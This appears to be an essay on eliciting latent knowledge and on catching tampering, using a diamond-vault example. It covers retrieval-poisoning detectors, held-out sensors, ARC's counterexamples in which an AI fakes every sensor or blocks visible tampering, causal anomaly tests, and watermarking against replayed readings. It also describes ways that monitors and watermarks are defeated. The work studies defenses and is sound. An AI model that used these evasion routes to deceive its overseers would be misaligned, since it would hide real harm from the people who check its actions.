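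False documents are already a practical problem for systems that look things up before answering. An attacker can plant a text claiming that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain and wait for the system to retrieve it. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on labelled activations from correct answers and from answers that followed planted texts. The detector gives a new answer the label of the example with the most similar activations. Across five language models and two question sets, it caught 97% to 99% of the answers that followed planted texts. On one of these sets, it wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct answers.

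These results show that activations can reveal outside tampering very well under some conditions. The detector had labelled examples of the attack, and the fact that Everest is the highest mountain appears often in many models' training data. The attackers also wrote their texts to match particular questions, which may have given those texts a recognisable style. The overall rates don't show how much the detector relied on each of these advantages, or how well it would detect a planted text that looks ordinary and contradicts nothing the model learned in training.

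*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) studies conflicts between a model's own knowledge and the statements it is given. Statements that agreed with the model's knowledge and statements that conflicted with it produced two separate clusters of hidden states. A probe trained to tell the clusters apart also worked on retrieved documents. When the probe finds a conflict, the system marks the conflicting statement so that the model gives it *more* weight. That makes sense if the documents are newer and more reliable than the model's training, but it would be disastrous if an attacker had written them. Because the probe detects only disagreement, people have to decide whether to trust the model or the document.

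The table shows what a conflict probe can be expected to do with four documents, if it works perfectly.

| Document | Conflicts with what the model learned | Concerns something the model knows nothing about |
|---|---|---|
| False | "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain": flagged | A wrong closing time for a local warehouse: passed |
| True | The name of a mayor elected since training: flagged | The right closing time for the warehouse: passed |

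The wrong closing time corresponds to the splice. The model represents the time it read, just as the predictor represents the camera's picture, and has nothing to compare that time with.

A model can sometimes find a conflict by calculation, without having learned the particular fact. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests this with chains of arithmetic in which an earlier result is wrong but not flagged. A linear probe detected the corrupted context almost perfectly, but its signal did not predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong, and the model didn't mention the problem or change its behaviour. Acting on the signal, by asking the model to try again or replacing the earlier result, corrected some wrong answers but made right ones wrong at a similar rate.

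The probe can succeed here because the evidence is in the prompt. If an earlier line gives 17 + 5 as 24, a model that can add has enough information to detect the mistake. If the line were instead a thermometer reading that someone had changed from 22 to 24 degrees, calculation would not reveal the change, because either reading would be normal for the room.

A more direct test with documents would be easy to build. Researchers could write 1,000 files on fictional warehouses, half of which close at 5 p.m. and half at 6 p.m., then choose 10 files at random and change 5 to 6 or 6 to 5. The altered files would have the same mix of closing times as the others, so any detector that reads only the model would have an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Careless alterations would be more informative. Detection should improve if some altered files gave a closing time of 9 p.m., which appears in none of the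 original files, or left the old time in a footnote. Researchers could then measure how much each kind of mistake helps detection and compare the results with the mistakes that real attackers make.

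## Ways to catch tampering that the model does not represent

If someone alters the closing times in a few warehouse files at random, no detector that reads only the model can identify the altered files. Phoning each warehouse would identify them, because the answer depends on the real closing time. A remedy for tampering that the model does not represent must either supply evidence that depends on the tampering, as the call does, or make the model compute something it currently doesn't.

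More computation can help if the input contains a trace of the tampering that the predictor discards or never follows up. The input from the night of the cable splice contains no such trace, so the owner needs new evidence.

### Making the predictor compute more

A predictor learns to compute whatever lowers its loss, so developers can add targets that it can predict correctly only by tracking the real state. The Alignment Research Center suggests trying this in a toy world, a grid with walls, rocks of various weights and colours, and a diamond on a pressure plate. The plate measures the weight on it, and two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push the rocks and the diamond. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The predictor receives the starting layout and the robot's actions, and forecasts the three readings at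 every step.

The robot could trap the robber. It could also push a diamond-coloured rock in front of each camera and a rock of the diamond's weight onto the plate. Once the rocks are in place, no reading depends on the diamond, and a predictor trained only on the readings can stop tracking it. If the predictor must also forecast the position of every object, losing track of the diamond would make its forecasts worse, just as ignoring the second glider would in the Game of Life.

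ARC assumes that people cannot read the extra targets, since if they could, they could use the targets to rate plans directly. The targets only make the predictor represent the diamond, and someone still has to find that representation. ARC expects finding it to be easy in its toy worlds, where a human simulator should be no easier to learn than a direct translator.

Extra training targets would fix the predictor that stops tracking the diamond once the sensors have been tampered with, and the one that leaves out a thief who has a perfect copy of the diamond's image. However, the developers need the true state during training. They can read it off the computer in a simulated grid, but in a real vault every target comes from some instrument, whose readings a thief could also fake. Extra targets also don't help with a robber who enters from outside the grid and does not appear in the starting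 layout.

In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, Wentworth suggests doing the missing calculation outside the predictor. Someone could extract what the predictor has learned about thieves and unlocked doors, combine it with the plan, work out that a theft is likely, and reject the plan.

Wentworth gives no method for this. A probe would not be enough, because the activations do not contain the answer. A method would have to assemble it from general knowledge stored in the weights. The result would still depend only on the predictor's weights and input, so it would be the same on the night of the splice as on any other night.

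### Sensors held out from the planner

Another sensor is the simplest source of new evidence. Wentworth's proposal divides the sensors into those whose readings, Obs, count towards the planner's score and those whose readings, Hold, do not. The predictor learns to forecast both. The planner chooses the plan *A* that maximises

E[*u*(Obs) | do(*A*)],

where *u* scores the readings and do(*A*) means that the AI carries out *A*. Since Hold does not appear in this expression, the planner gains nothing by faking the held-out readings. If faking them would use up resources that could improve Obs, it will leave them alone. The owner can therefore compare the two forecasts and reject a plan when they contradict each other.

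This check compares forecasts, so it catches only tampering that the predictor predicts. To catch the splice, the owner has to compare real readings afterward. Suppose the pedestal stands on a scale wired to its own recorder. In the morning, the video shows a diamond, but the recorder shows that the weight vanished at midnight. The limit on internal detectors does not apply to the scale's reading because it was not part of the predictor's input.

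A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a fake meant for the sensors that count can also fool the held-out ones by accident. If two cameras hang side by side and only one counts, a screen some distance away blocks the view of both. Another commenter expected this problem to get worse as more cameras count. A picture over the lens is enough to fool one camera, but the easiest way to fool a whole grid may be a counterfeit diamond, which also fools the held-out cameras. Held-out sensors should therefore measure something quite different from the others. A scale is less likely than a second camera to be fooled by accident, though a thief who wants to fool the owner may still leave a stone of the right weight.

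One commenter argued, and Wentworth agreed, that developers can use the check only once, because redesigning the AI whenever the sensors disagree starts to select for designs that fool both kinds of sensor. A third participant thought the evidence from the check would instead weaken gradually, because each failure suggests that this way of building AIs tends to produce tampering.

A made-up example shows how fast that could happen. Suppose the developers think it equally likely that their method produces tampering in 10% of designs or in 90%, and that one tampering design in ten also fools the held-out sensors. If the first design passes the check, there is a 91% chance that it is honest. If one design fails and the next passes, the chance that the passing design is honest falls to 69%, and after two failures it is 55%. These figures assume that the developers draw a fresh design each time.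 If they instead adjust the failed design until it passes, more than one tampering design in ten will fool both sets of sensors, and a pass will be even weaker evidence of honesty.

### Tampering that no sensor reveals

ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases in which extra sensors fail completely. If developers show the held-out readings to the people who label the reporter's training data, the reporter could become a human simulator that predicts those readings too. An AI might also notice the extra sensors, or infer their locations from where the owner has put sensors before.

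Another proposal requires fewer sensors. Developers place sensors at random, train a predictor to map a sensor's description to its reading, and then use it to predict what a sensor they never installed would show, such as a camera behind the pedestal. In training, however, every description came with a real sensor. If the predictor has good evidence that there is no camera behind the pedestal, it may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and its forecast may not resemble a view of the room. Even an accurate forecast may be unhelpful, because if the AI finds and tampers with every sensor, a camera behind the pedestal would have shown a fake image too.

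In ARC's most extreme case, the AI has secretly built tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with imitations. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk. No sensor could show that the objects had been replaced, because the machines control everything a sensor could respond to.

The owner might ask another AI to design an experiment that exposes the tampering, for example by explaining how to build an X-ray machine. The experiment fails if the first AI has also tampered with the instruments that record its result, and an AI that designs experiments could design one that fakes evidence of tampering in a normal room. The owner could guard against faked evidence by being suspicious only when a very short experiment finds something wrong, but this rule can miss thorough tampering. In ARC's example, tampering that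 takes *N* steps to undo takes 10*N* + 100 steps to carry out. Tampering that took 200 steps then takes 10 to expose, far fewer than it would take to fake the evidence. But tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300 to expose, while someone could tamper with a normal room from scratch in 200, so the thoroughly tampered room would look safer than the normal one.

Looking for similar plans that tamper visibly may not work either. This method depends on a plan that puts a perfect diamond on the screen being similar to one that puts up something absurd. ARC imagines an AI that begins by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any small change to the plan then stops the AI, so no similar plan tampers visibly.

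ARC claims only that these cases are possible and says that the proposals may work in practice. In all of these cases, the owner's own AI does the tampering. Its plan to build tiny machines therefore passes through the predictor, where an internal detector may find evidence that the sensors lack. The predictor may represent nothing about a theft by a human, but a human thief cannot build such machines, so a scale under the pedestal may be enough to catch the theft. Neither the detector nor the scale would catch an outside AI that could build the machines.

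### Whether a change spreads

When two sensors disagree, the owner still has to decide which one to believe. A real change affects whatever depends on it, while a false reading changes only the reading. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) turns this difference into a statistical test. In the paper, "mechanistic" refers to processes in the world, such as how a taxi fare depends on distance, and not to the computation inside a neural network that mechanistic anomaly detection examines.

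Their model gives each quantity *j* a true value *X\*ⱼ* and a recorded value *Xⱼ*. Normally the true value follows from its causes plus some noise, and the record matches it:

*X\*ⱼ* = *fⱼ*(causes of *j*, noise), *Xⱼ* = *X\*ⱼ*

A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value, while a mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value and so affects everything downstream. The model treats anomalies as rare and independent, so it favours an explanation that needs one failure over one that needs two.

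Records of New York taxi rides contain examples of both kinds. One ride has a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, but it took 12 seconds, cost $2.50 and ended almost exactly where it began. A single error in the recorded distance explains all of this. Another ride covered 1.8 miles in eight and a half minutes and cost $52. The high fare carried over into the total, so the fare itself was unusual, not just the record of it. The metadata shows that the driver applied the flat rate for rides to and from Kennedy Airport.

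In the vault, suppose the owner lends the diamond out on one night in 100, the detector doesn't have the schedule, and each sensor gives a false reading on one night in 1,000. The camera shows the diamond but the scale reads zero. Either the diamond is away and the camera is wrong, with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, or the diamond is there and the scale is wrong, with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The test would attribute the mismatch to the scale. Now add a beam of light that a diamond on the pedestal would scatter, and suppose it reaches the far wall undisturbed. If the diamond is there, both the scale and the beam sensor must be wrong, which has a probability of about one in a million. It is now ten times as likely that the diamond is away and the camera is wrong. The true odds of a false camera reading are even higher, because the model treats camera errors and the diamond's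 absence as independent, while thieves fake the camera on the same nights they take the diamond.

The camera alone would not have been enough. Suhr and colleagues show that if nothing the sensors measure depends on a quantity, the two kinds of anomaly look exactly alike, however much data there is. For quantities that do affect others, they prove that the rates of both kinds can almost always be recovered if the causal graph (a map of which quantities affect which) is known and certain assumptions hold about the form of the equations and the noise. The test also assumes that no hidden cause affects two of the true values at once.

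When given the correct graph, the algorithm ranked about 90% of the true sources of medium-sized anomalies near the top of its list on data from a physical test rig. Every method tested did poorly at finding the sources of weak anomalies in measurements of proteins in human cells. When the algorithm had to learn the test rig's graph from data, the learned graph was mostly wrong and the results got worse. Deleting 20 arrows from the correct graph lowered the 90% figure by about 15 percentage points.

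A thief can defeat this test by faking the scale and the beam sensor along with the camera. The readings then agree, and the most probable explanation is that nothing has failed. The owner's AI can also accidentally undermine the test. Suppose the controller turns down the lamps whenever the camera shows that all is well. A faked camera image then changes the real lighting, so the false reading has downstream effects, as a real change would. Suhr and colleagues list this kind of feedback as a violation of their assumptions.

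### A secret signal that a recording lacks

The owner can also change something in the vault at random and check whether the sensors respond. A commenter on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggested giving the camera a deliberate flaw, such as a scratch or a watermark, that a thief who knew only about the diamond would not reproduce. A fixed scratch would not expose the splice, because the thief's recording came from the same camera and shows the scratch too, so the mark has to keep changing in a way the thief cannot predict.

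Control engineers have developed this idea as physical watermarking. In an abstract for a *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli describes an attacker who records a plant's normal sensor readings and replays them while disrupting the plant. Sinopoli compares this to intruders replaying security videos.

A heated room shows how the method works. Let *y*ₜ be the temperature at step *t* and *u*ₜ the heater setting, with

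*y*ₜ₊₁ = *a y*ₜ + *b u*ₜ + *w*ₜ,

where *a* and *b* are known numbers and *w*ₜ is random noise from draughts and the like. The controller chooses a setting *ū*ₜ from the latest reported temperature *z*ₜ, then adds a small secret random amount *e*ₜ, so that *u*ₜ = *ū*ₜ + *e*ₜ. A detector calculates how far each report differs from what the heater setting should have produced:

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ₊₁ − *a z*ₜ − *b*(*ū*ₜ + *e*ₜ)

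If the reports are honest, *z* equals *y* and only the noise *w*ₜ remains. Suppose instead that a thief replays readings from τ steps earlier. The controller reacts to the old readings as it did the first time, so *ū*ₜ takes its old value and cancels out. What remains is

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ₋τ + *b*(*e*ₜ₋τ − *e*ₜ).

The recording contains the effect of the old secret signal but not of the current one. As *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out, *r* is then correlated with *e*ₜ, and a detector can find this correlation.

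Without the secret signal, only *w*ₜ₋τ would remain, ordinary noise from an earlier time. *DynaMark* (2025) finds the same for machine tool controllers. Without a watermark, the test cannot distinguish normal operation from a replay recorded under similar working conditions. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) adds an exception for unstable systems, where a long replay eventually becomes detectable because the error grows without limit.

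The usual detector adds up the squared errors over a window of recent steps, divides by the errors' normal variance, and raises an alarm when the result, *g*, exceeds a threshold. Suppose *b* is 1, the noise has variance 1, the secret signal has variance 0.25, and the window is 100 steps long. Untampered readings give *g* an average of 100. In a replay, the old and new signals each add 0.25 to the variance of *r*, which raises the average to 150. With a threshold of 136, the alarm goes off for about 1% of untampered windows and, if the recording is more than 100 steps old, about 74% of replayed ones.

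The secret signal also disturbs the room, increasing the variance of the temperature by 25% in this example. A signal with variance 1 would make detection almost certain within a single window, but it would double the variance of the temperature. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) design countermeasures that give up some control performance to raise the chance of detection. SCADA systems are the networks that operators use to supervise industrial plants. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) proves that, in linear systems, related tests can detect a wider class of false readings than just replays.

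*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the splice, using a robot that works near a person and relies on a camera. The researchers replaced the live video with video from another run that had started in the same state, while the real robot kept moving. The detector caught none of 30 replays when the robot's commands carried no secret signal, and 29 of 30 when they did, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. The signal clearly improved detection, though 30 runs are too few to fix the rate precisely, and a true rate of around 83% would still be compatible with the result.

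The vault's lamps could carry a hidden signal that helps expose spliced video. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes LED lights that switch between two mixtures of colours 15 times a second. People cannot perceive the switching, but an ordinary camera records it. If the owner secretly varied the pattern from night to night, a recording from last week would show the wrong pattern. Given both tonight's pattern and the video, a predictor that tracks the lighting closely might then represent the splice in hindsight, as a mismatch between the two. An internal detector could look for that mismatch.

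An attacker who learns the secret signal can add its effect to the fake readings. In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) show that if the attacker knows the signal exactly, the error looks normal again once any initial mismatch has died away. Their attacker eavesdrops on both the commands and the sensors to get the signal, and uses an adaptive filter to learn how the plant responds. They propose using several watermarks instead of one and report that this also catches the eavesdropper.

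Relaying the real response is harder to prevent. *MoSign* (2026), which uses changing watermarks to authenticate people's movements in virtual reality, rejected every replay that was more than one time period late or came from another session. However, it accepts a delay of about ten seconds to allow for differences between clocks, and it doesn't claim to detect live relays, which no scheme of this type could. In the vault, a thief could copy the flicker of the real lamps onto a synthetic picture in real time. An easier method would be to leave the camera alone and put a replica on the pedestal. The light on the replica would flicker correctly, so the watermark would confirm that the video of the room is live but not that the stone in it is the diamond.

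### Signed readings and unannounced visits

A digital signature protects the video sent over the cable without disturbing the room. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each frame, and the monitor checks it. A thief who lacks the key cannot produce a valid signature for a new frame, but could replay old frames with their original signatures. Each signature must therefore also cover the time or a fresh random number from the monitor, so that the spliced recording fails the check. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues note that most industrial control protocols came without such protection, and that adding it can be expensive. They recommend watermarks as a second layer in case an attacker gets past the cryptography.

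The signature protects the frame only after the camera has produced it, and a thief who extracts the key from the camera can sign anything. *NOWA* (2025) adds protection slightly earlier, using a mask in the camera's aperture that leaves an invisible pattern in the light before it reaches the sensor. Later edits disturb the pattern, and a detector can locate them in the image. But light from a photograph of the diamond passes through the same mask and gets the same pattern, so neither method reveals a photograph placed in front of the lens.

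A guard who walks into the vault can check for a theft without relying on the camera, the cable or the predictor. The pedestal stays empty after a theft, so if a guard visits on a randomly chosen 10% of nights, the chance that the theft goes unnoticed for 30 nights is about 4%. The nights have to be random and secret, because a thief who knows the schedule can fake the feed the evening after a visit and may have weeks before the next one.

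Random visits are also the only remedy that shows the owner how often tampering happens on nights when nothing looked wrong, and that provides correct labels for some of the nights people had labelled "safe" from the video. With enough of these labels, the owner might discover clues such as the thieves' van.

A convincing replica fools a guard who only glances at the pedestal, so the guard should test the stone with a tool. ARC's warning about experiments also applies here, because a test chosen by the AI under suspicion may itself be part of the tampering. A simple test, such as scratching sapphire with the stone, is safer because people understand why it works.
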